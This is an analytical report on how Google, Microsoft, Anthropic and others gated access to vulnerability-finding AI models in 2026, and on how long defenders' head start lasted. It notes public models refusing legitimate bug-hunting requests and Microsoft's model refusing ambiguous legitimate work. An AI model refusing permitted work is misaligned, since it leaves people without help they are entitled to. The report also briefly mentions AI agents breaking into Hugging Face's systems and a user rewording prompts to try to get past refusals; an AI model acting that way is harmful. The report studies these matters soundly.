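| Every run has a 15% chance of finding any flaw | 15% | 56% | 80% |
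| Half the flaws have a 30% chance, half have none | 15% | 42% | 49% |
| It always finds 15% of the flaws and never finds the rest | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the second case, even a thousand runs would find only half the flaws, and a customer would need a different model to find the rest. In the third, repeating the search wastes money.

In Google's 2024 Naptime tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with one attempt and 0.55 with 20 on the harder set of memory flaws. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 32 percent chance of finding a given flaw, 20 of them would have found nearly every flaw. Popa and Flynn acknowledge that basic models can get stuck finding the same issue repeatedly, but they say 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new code paths and vulnerabilities as the number of runs rose.

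False alarms also add up over repeated runs. If each run has a 5 percent chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, ten independent runs have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false report. Repeated searching is therefore much more useful when the results are easy to check, for example by trying to exploit each flaw in a sandbox, as CodeMender does.

### What Google measured in July

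Google called 3.5 Flash Cyber competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Google labeled its chart "pass@1", which normally means one attempt per task, although CodeMender could call the model up to five times for each report.

The label is defensible because the agent submitted only one report. But the rival models' scores came from their developers, who may have used the models differently. A comparison at equal cost would have tested Google's argument better.

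In the test on Chrome's V8 engine, each model had the same number of runs. 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed issues, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The special training thus increased the number of issues found by about 17 percent. Neither of the other models found 10 of the 55. At least one of them found each of the remaining 45, so the ordinary model, with 47, must have found at least two that the security model missed. A customer with access to both Flash models would therefore do best to run both.

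Google also tested the models on unpublished flaws found by Chrome's system for scanning new code changes, which no model could have learned about in training. 3.5 Flash Cyber did much better than the ordinary version. Google left out recent rivals, including Anthropic's models after Opus 4.6, because their safeguards made them refuse the task, so the test can't show whether Google's model was more skilled than they were. Google was a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it presumably had access to Mythos Preview, which would have been a more informative comparison.

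A third test used critical, hard-to-find flaws that Google's Big Sleep team chose from complex programs such as Chrome and Safari. The security model again beat the ordinary 3.5 Flash, as well as the newer 3.6 Flash. Google ran the security model without safeguards but did not say whether it had removed them from the ordinary models too, so refusals by those models may explain part of the gap.

TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) points out that Google did not publish a false-positive rate, the share of patches that developers accepted, or any figures on regressions. All 55 issues in V8 were confirmed, but reviewers may have had to reject hundreds of other reports first.

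In two hours, 3.5 Flash Cyber found remote code execution flaws in public interfaces of Google's own cloud services, as well as a memory flaw in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard defenses: the random placement of programs in memory, and a rule that memory can be writable or executable but not both.

That result supports Google's stated reason for limiting the model to governments and trusted partners, that the technology is dual-use. Google wanted them to fix flaws before attackers found them. A shortage of computing power probably wasn't the reason, since Google was advertising the model as cheap to run. The low cost makes misuse more worrying, because a criminal group could also afford many runs. TechRepublic notes that in May Google had documented a zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI.

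### The Fairwind Program

In July Google had not published a price or said how it would choose partners. On September 2 it launched the Fairwind Program, which set out who had priority. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, names three groups:

- governments and national cybersecurity authorities;
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance;
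- technology companies whose software many others depend on.

The third group is small, but a fix there can protect millions of people who have never heard of the program.

According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants, looking at their security history and whether they have acted ethically. Partners may use the models for dual-use work such as authorized threat simulation, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but only for defense or academic research.

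A partner may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams. Each person needs an individual login that resists phishing, so a fake login page can't capture everything an attacker needs to get in. The partner must also track which employees have access and how they use it. A bank therefore couldn't give the model to all its programmers, even though they write the code that needs fixing. Its security team would have to find the flaws and pass on the patches.

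Google's partners may not share or sell access to the models. OpenAI let security companies build a version of GPT-5.5 into the products they sold. Google's rule means fewer people can use its models, but it also prevents a hospital without its own security team from using them through a security firm's product.

Google counted more than 650 Fairwind partners at launch. According to SiliconANGLE, they included the security firm CrowdStrike and the software companies Snowflake and Datadog. Google DeepMind gives its cyber models only to "a set of" these partners and has not said how many, so the total can't be compared directly with the membership of Project Glasswing, which was about 200 after its expansion in June. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public models, so it is unclear what the other Fairwind partners gain from membership, apart from perhaps getting the cyber models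 sooner when Google expands access.

Flynn argues for early access because defenders need an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. Mandiant estimates, in a figure cited by TechRepublic, that attackers begin exploiting a vulnerability an average of seven days before a patch is available. Installing patches faster doesn't help during those seven days, but a defender who finds the flaw first can close it before the attack begins.

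The program also benefits Google's cloud business. Applicants have to contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those who aren't customers to a page on getting started with its cloud. This is practical because CodeMender runs on Google's computers, but it means a power company that keeps its systems with Amazon would have to become a Google customer to apply. The background checks and limits on staff make the product harder to sell, so fear of misuse explains them much better than commercial interest does.

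### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Fairwind's first restricted model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google released the same day as a successor to 3.5 Flash Cyber. It has looser safeguards than the public 3.8 Flash. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that it prioritized fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them, to favor defenders.

SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2 percent on CyberGym, higher than Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the best models' scores were by then so close that the benchmark was little help in telling which was better; GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6 percent in June. CyberGym also covers only C and C++ programs. On Google's own test, which uses code in 20 programming languages, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, but outsiders can't run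 that test on other models.

The evidence on patching is more useful because an outside company, Collinear, ran the test, CWE-Bench. The model fixed 47.2 percent of the flaws on the first attempt, while a leading larger model fixed 47.8 percent at a much higher cost. This supports the case for small models. But more than half of the first patches failed, so a customer would need good tests and a careful reviewer.

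Google's other results come from its own teams:

- The Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from 3.8 Flash Cyber as from the best commercial models. Google did not give the number of patches or say whether it counted refusals as failures.
- Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, found that the model detected 7.5 to 9.7 percent more flaws in its penetration testing benchmark than other leading models, for between a half and a fifth of the cost.
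- Google's cloud researchers used it to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours. Google says such a discovery usually takes months.

Google's September announcements included comments from Fairwind partners, but no partner appears to have published a detailed account of its results like Cloudflare's on Mythos Preview. Such an account from a hospital or telephone company would show whether Google's model works as well for outside users as it does for Google.

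### Argon and Carbon

On September 30, Google extended this kind of early access to Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that Google presented as suited to coding, office work and cyber defense (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Trusted defenders got it first, without cyber safeguards, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google chose the first users through Fairwind and said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

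Google's delay of its flagship, like OpenAI's delay of Astra, is fairly good evidence that the company took the risk seriously, because it also postponed sales to programmers and office workers with no interest in security. But the delay also gave Google time to finish preparing the public version.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28. It gave the model first to a subset of cyber defenders and planned to add more partners gradually through Fairwind, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release model testing, which may have contributed to the delay for everyone else.

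Google tested Carbon without safeguards and reported scores of 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, 54.8 percent on ExploitGym and 71.0 percent on CWE-Bench. OpenAI's specialized GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym. The two companies may have used different harnesses or versions of the test, so the difference doesn't prove that Carbon is better at building exploits. But the results suggest that a general model can compete with a specialized one, and that restricting only a developer's security models may leave similar skills in its public ones.

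Carbon's CWE-Bench score also complicates Google's case for small models. At 71.0 percent, it is far above the 47.2 percent that 3.8 Flash Cyber scored eight weeks earlier, assuming the test had not changed. Carbon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, about 2.7 times the price of the ordinary 3.8 Flash. If Flash Cyber costs the same as the ordinary version and uses as many tokens per task as Carbon, a customer could run it twice for less than the price of running Carbon once. Two independent attempts would produce at least one correct patch about 72 percent of the time, roughly matching Carbon. But the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and the customer would still have to work out which patch was correct. The small model has a clearer advantage in searching for flaws, because a crash can confirm that an attempt succeeded.

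Carbon is no longer limited to defenders. On November 10, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it. Developers can reach it through Google's API and companies through Gemini for business, while AI Ultra subscribers were getting it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool (Newzroom dot Africa, *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises*, 2026).

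The public version can block requests to write exploits, but Google also offers a different version to selected organizations. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes an early-access program for Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators. The program includes CodeMender and Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a model with "enhanced cybersecurity capabilities". It is unclear whether Google gave this version extra training or only loosened its safeguards. Either way, the arrangement is much the same as Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

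### Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft announced its first in-house security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, on July 27, six days after 3.5 Flash Cyber. It works inside MDASH, a harness with more than 100 agents that find, check and fix vulnerabilities. An earlier version of MDASH, using other models, had found 16 previously unknown flaws in Windows, four of which let an attacker run code remotely. Microsoft fixed all 16 in May.

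Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion at a time. Its mixture-of-experts design sends each piece of text through a few specialized parts of the model, which saves computing power. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) says the model can handle up to 90 percent of the tasks in MDASH, leaving the hardest 10 percent to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Microsoft thus reserves the expensive model for the tasks that need it, whereas Google runs a small model many times.

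Suleyman and Gallot advertise "world-class performance at 50% of the cost of leading models", but the 50 percent is relative to Microsoft's own previous setup, which used three OpenAI models. One of those was the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which may be why moving 90 percent of the tasks to a cheap model only halved the cost.

With the new model, MDASH's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4 to 95.95 percent, about 12 points above Mythos. Microsoft later added a note to its *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) explaining that this was an "any-crash" score. Suppose the task is to reproduce the caption flaw in the photo viewer, and the agent instead crashes the program with a malformed date. Under this rule the attempt counts as a success, though the agent hasn't found the intended flaw. An unexpected crash can be valuable in real work, but the score isn't comparable with a rival's score under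 a stricter rule. Microsoft also did not say whether the earlier 88.4 percent was an any-crash score, so the change of models may not account for the whole improvement.

The model performed much worse on its own. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.314 on CVEBench, a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which cover the operating system kernel, ordinary programs and browsers. Microsoft used a simple harness for these tests and left the model's safety training in place. The zeros could therefore mean that the model couldn't build the exploits, that it refused to try, or both.

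Refusals are probably part of the explanation, because Microsoft designed the model to be cautious. OpenAI and Google gave approved customers models that refuse less than the public versions. Microsoft trained its model to do defensive work such as patching and to refuse offensive work such as deploying malware. It warns that the model may also refuse legitimate requests that are ambiguous or lack context. Microsoft may relax these restrictions after seeing how customers use the model. For now, a penetration tester would probably get more help from one of OpenAI's Cyber models.

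Microsoft's security staff tested the model's safeguards with more than a million automated conversations that tried to persuade it to do forbidden work. They tested its abilities on a network with no connection to the internet or to Microsoft's own systems. An outside firm, which Microsoft did not name, also assessed the model and found no critical problems.

### Project Perception

Microsoft announced a larger system called Project Perception on the same day. Its "red" agents look for ways to break in, "blue" agents rank those weaknesses by importance, and "green" agents fix them. At a company that stores private photo albums, for example, a red agent might find that any user can download any album. A blue agent would see that the server is open to the internet and rank the flaw first, and a green agent would write the missing permission check. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces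 its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026), a person still has to approve actions with a large effect. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had to "earn the right" to give the agents more freedom.

Perception entered what Microsoft called a public preview on August 3, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes it as a preview for business customers who were already testing MDASH. Customers pay for Perception by usage. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is in private preview, works only inside MDASH, and is available only to customers Microsoft has reviewed and approved.

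Microsoft says it imposed these restrictions because security work is dual-use. It has published weaker evidence of danger than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all described working exploits that their models had built. Microsoft planned to adjust the model's refusals during the preview, which suggests that it also wanted to learn how well the model worked, as it had with Security Copilot in 2023. Tying the model to MDASH makes misuse harder because customers can't connect it to their own harness, but it also gives them a reason to buy Microsoft's security products.

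## Who was left out, and how long the head start lasted

Developers defend limited release by arguing that if the makers of widely used software get a capable model first, they can fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same ability, which makes everyone who uses it safer. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If one of them released such a model without safeguards, it would become far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software.

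This argument depends on how long the head start lasts and who gets it. Critics disputed both, and some doubted that Mythos Preview was special enough to justify a head start.

### From 13 days to 140

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic says the finder then waits, by convention, about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. A defender had to find a flaw at least 14 days before the head start ended for an average patch to be ready in time, and at least 59 days before to give users the full 45 days as well.

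| Restricted system | What ended the head start | Length in days | Last day to find a flaw and still patch it | Last day that also leaves 45 days to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, from September 30, 2026 | Public release, October 13 | 13 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, from April 7, 2026 | Public access to GPT-5.5, by April 30 | At most 23 | Day 9 | None |
| Mythos Preview | Release of Fable 5, June 9 | 63 | Day 49 | Day 4 |
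| Aardvark, from October 30, 2025 | Opening to paying customers, March 6, 2026 | 127 | Day 113 | Day 68 |
| Mythos Preview | Download of GLM-5.3, August 25 | 140 | Day 126 | Day 81 |

Only the last two periods are longer than the usual 90-day disclosure period. But 90 days is a deadline and doesn't show how long fixes take. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the median time to a fix was 96 to 119 days. The two-week average is probably too low, since by November only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known patch.

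Aardvark's 127-day limited beta gave participants hardly any head start. OpenAI limited access mainly because the agent needed work. The underlying model, GPT-5, was public the whole time, so an attacker could have built a similar harness around it.

Some defenders had a longer lead than Argon's 13 days. Google's security company Wiz used the model to find a set of flaws called PHP2Shell on August 19, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). That was 55 days before the public release. The 13-day figure also doesn't account for safeguards in the public version of Argon, which can block exploit requests that trusted defenders are allowed to make. Gemini 4 Carbon also reached the public 13 days after Google announced it.

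The head start is hardest to measure for Mythos Preview, because people disagree about which public model was comparable. When Anthropic announced it, the Council on Foreign Relations relayed an estimate that OpenAI was about six months behind. But on April 30, Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody was defending the network.

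That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's attack simulations. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that the version Anthropic gave to partners was seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Epoch also says that some of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were too easy to separate them. The 23-day estimate is therefore probably too short for exploit building.

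Fable 5 was certainly comparable to Mythos Preview, since it was the same model as Mythos 5, which was slightly better. Axios observed that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic said that its safeguards had become robust enough and that it had deliberately made them cautious. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 handed security questions over to the older Opus 4.8. The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of the same class, but an attacker who wanted its hacking skills still had to get past the safeguards.

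### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards matter much less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can often remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't monitor them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between the best closed and best open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The lag was 6 to 10 months in 2025. It had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by June 2026, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's models from November 2025 and February 2026.

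Open-weight models were cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long run in an attack simulation cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. The next strong open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did fall well short in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main results:

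- On ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice. The most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.
- In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It did complete the attack once in ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

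On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. The company judged the model so capable that it delayed the download by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai had also added filters and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but critics replied that such protections are harder to enforce once people have their own copies. The model became available for download on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so the partners had a head start of 11 days.

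It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in September that the model had "Mythos-class" hacking abilities and weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in presenting a rival's open model as dangerous, but also in not admitting that a free model has caught up. If Barry's estimate is right, the head start over downloadable models lasted longer than 140 days.

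Some people think open models help defenders at least as much as attackers. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned that strong open-weight models would worsen the threat, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's results as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated.

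### Banks and governments outside the United States

Nearly all of Project Glasswing's launch partners were American companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, though a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also taken part from the start. Other US banks got access in the following weeks.

In late April, Germany's central bank urged the European Union to demand access to Mythos Preview, arguing that banks could not realistically test their defenses against an attacker who had the model without having it themselves (The Next Web). European Commission officials and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were due to discuss the model at the European Parliament on May 6. Anthropic declined to attend because of short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

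The US government was also an obstacle. Payment Expert (2026) reports that Anthropic had been talking with European banks for weeks when the government intervened on national security grounds. Officials feared that the model might fall into the wrong hands or spread too widely overseas. The concern about misuse is reasonable, but restricting access this way divides defenders by nationality, even though banks in Frankfurt and New York need protection from the same criminals.

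Excluded banks still benefit when Microsoft, Apple or Cisco fixes its products. Payment Expert expected Glasswing's participants to share findings with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. But neither the fixes nor the shared findings would help a bank find flaws in the payment software its own staff wrote decades ago.

Regulators told banks not to wait for access to Mythos Preview. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank acknowledged that euro area banks had no access, but said this was "no excuse for inertia", according to Start Magazine. Claudia Buch, the ECB's chief supervisor, told bank executives to prioritize protecting systems connected to the internet (Euronext). In Britain, a government adviser on AI called the banks' lack of access a wake-up call (Euronext's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The regulators'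 advice is sound whether or not a bank has the model, since many attacks rely on old flaws and stolen passwords.

Access widened in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, reportedly including ENISA. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* put the total at several hundred organizations worldwide, which is more than Anthropic's own figures suggest. Days later, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for anyone to download, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out. Both attackers and foreign security teams that had just lost access to Anthropic's models could use it.

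OpenAI made agreements with several governments and EU institutions that same month, and Google later offered its models to agencies and banks in Japan. By the fall, governments in rich countries had several ways to get a restricted model, though a US export order could still interrupt their access.

### Small firms, researchers and volunteers

Consultants who work alone and volunteers who maintain software libraries usually don't have lawyers to read an access agreement or staff to meet its security requirements, as large companies do. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that vetting is a practical response to a dual-use model. But he argues that it mainly protects companies that can afford the contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budget and must deal with whatever the companies' tools find.

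Ordinary models could also be less useful to people outside the program. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog I've done some things, describes a tool the blogger had built to look for bugs in his own projects. When he tried Google's Antigravity coding tool on nine pieces of code, it refused eight times, and rewording the request to leave out terms such as "exploitable" did not help. He had to pay separately to use Gemini through Google's API, even though he already had a subscription.

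Developers answered some of these complaints. In May, Anthropic offered qualifying customers' security teams the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview: sets of instructions for common tasks, a program that builds threat models, and a harness. These tools work with public models, which Anthropic said could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Cisco published a design for a similar system. By October, individuals could apply for the lowest tier of access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had also offered free scans to open-source projects by then.

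For volunteer maintainers, access to a model solves only part of the problem. After Stenberg's wait for Mythos Preview, the model found one minor vulnerability in curl, and checking its findings took hours, on top of all the reports other people were sending him. Such a project may gain more from a paid engineer than from access to the model. A small security firm, by contrast, finds flaws for a living and can lose customers to a larger competitor that has the better model.

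### Unauthorized access in April

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview without approval since the day Anthropic announced it. The group got access partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with help from information that had leaked earlier (Fortune (2026)). The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story came out about two weeks after the announcement.

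Anthropic said it was investigating. It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and a spokesperson said the breach was confined to the contractor's environment (SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*). That is reassuring about Anthropic's other data, but much less so about the limited release, which was meant to control who used the model. The group did not need to break into Anthropic's core systems to use it.

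The contractor was not one of the named Glasswing partners, but partners create the same kind of risk because each has its own employees, suppliers and passwords. Suppose every organization with access has an independent 1 percent chance each year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. With 200, it is about 87 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why strict security rules matter more as more defenders are admitted. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) makes the related point that a developer's decision to admit a company doesn't mean the company is ready to use such a model.

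A developer can cut off an intruder's access to a closed model, whereas it can't recall a downloaded one. But it has to notice the intruder first, and in this case the group apparently kept using the model for weeks. OpenAI and Google later set stricter login rules, and Google made partners track their employees' use. After other security incidents, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

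### Tests on flaws that Mythos Preview found

If public models could have found the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview might have kept little from attackers. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested this within days of the launch. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he gave small, cheap models the code from two of Anthropic's best-known examples.

One was a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. All eight models detected it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers wrapping around when they get too large. Only one of the eight fully explained it, and another described the code as robust.

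Fort gave the small models the faulty function by itself, told them how data from the network reached it, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities, but Mythos Preview had to find the function among the files of an entire operating system. Fort said his tests did not show that small models could do that.

Chase Brower, a reader, then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times. All six found the original flaw every time, but only one consistently identified the repaired code as safe. In a whole program, where nearly every function is safe, false alarms could far outnumber the real flaws.

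Fort replied that this supports his main argument, that the system around the model matters more than the model. A good harness can discard false alarms, and cheap models can be run across all of the code. AISLE sells this expertise, so it benefits if people believe him, but it also produced further evidence. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with a model as small as the one in the first test. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort adds that his company's system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it, and that FreeBSD's developers confirmed all three.

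Two other tests used stronger public models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc Security gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 an open-source coding agent. Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Both always found a flaw that made Botan, a cryptography library, accept a forged certificate. On a flaw in wolfSSL, both found the right part of the code but misunderstood the rule that the flaw broke. Scanning cost less than $30 per file.

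*Will It Mythos?* tested models on nine flaws from Anthropic's published list. The author told each model only which file to examine and let it read the rest of the project. The best models that completed the test, including GPT-5.5, found about four of the nine, fewer than he had expected. He ran each model only once per flaw, so a repeat could change the ranking, and one small model benefited from extra attempts after crashes. Naming the file is less of a hint than it seems, because a harness can go through every file, as Anthropic's did.

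The choice of flaws favored each model in a different way. The author included only flaws that Opus could understand when someone pointed them out, which excluded the hardest ones. But Mythos Preview had found every flaw in the test, so it would score nine out of nine by definition. A fair comparison would also include flaws that other models had found and Mythos Preview had missed, such as the three in FreeBSD.

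Public models kept improving. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that in June the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos when searching for particular kinds of flaws. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, had already pointed to a smaller model that did as well but needed a more elaborate harness and instructions.

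Together, the tests are good evidence that restricting Mythos Preview did not stop capable attackers from finding flaws with AI, and Epoch AI came to a similar view. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 level, but this may be partly because they suddenly spent more on looking.

The tests provide much less evidence about exploits, which worried Anthropic most. Fort's small models could explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to fit a large attack into a small space. Some suggested other methods, which Fort did not test. AISI's early tests support Anthropic on this point. In an open letter on April 15, the British government wrote that these tests had shown Mythos Preview to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had assessed (Reuters).

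### Marketing or a shortage of computers

Some critics thought Anthropic was using fear to attract attention until it had enough computers to serve everyone. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report in which several people with knowledge of the matter said Anthropic was holding the model back for lack of computing power. *Will It Mythos?* also suggests that the model may have been too expensive to offer widely.

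A shortage of computing power probably played a part. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in most subscriptions for only two weeks. Subscribers then had to pay for their use until Anthropic could include it again, according to TechCentral.ie. But answering a question about a buffer overflow doesn't take more computing power than answering one about a spreadsheet, so a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic blocked security work in Fable 5 while giving vetted organizations the same model without the block.

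The marketing charge is harder to test, because a company can benefit from a true warning. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on danger as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, but considers it reasonable to have separate restricted and public models while security teams prepare. Anthropic could have answered the critics better by publishing how Mythos Preview and its older models performed on the same code, with the same harness and budget. Mozilla's experience suggests that this comparison would have shown a smaller difference in finding flaws than the headlines implied.

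### Black October and after

In October 2026, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". The disclosures included PHP2Shell, which Wiz had found with Argon in August, and flaws in GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes the month as the moment when the risks of AI in security began to materialize, though his best guess is that much of the activity came from people trying to patch the internet. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

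PHP2Shell shows how a head start can help defenders. A defender found the flaws about two months before the public learned of them, using a model that most people could not yet access. But the defender was a security company owned by the model's developer, and the many small businesses that run PHP websites had to react when the news came out.

By December, public models had abilities well beyond those that had worried Anthropic in April. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. No security team was defending the network, a setup error gave the model an advantage, and AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that restrict the public version. Anyone can now use Astra for other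 work, so mainly those safeguards, rather than a list of approved partners, keep the public from using its hacking skills.
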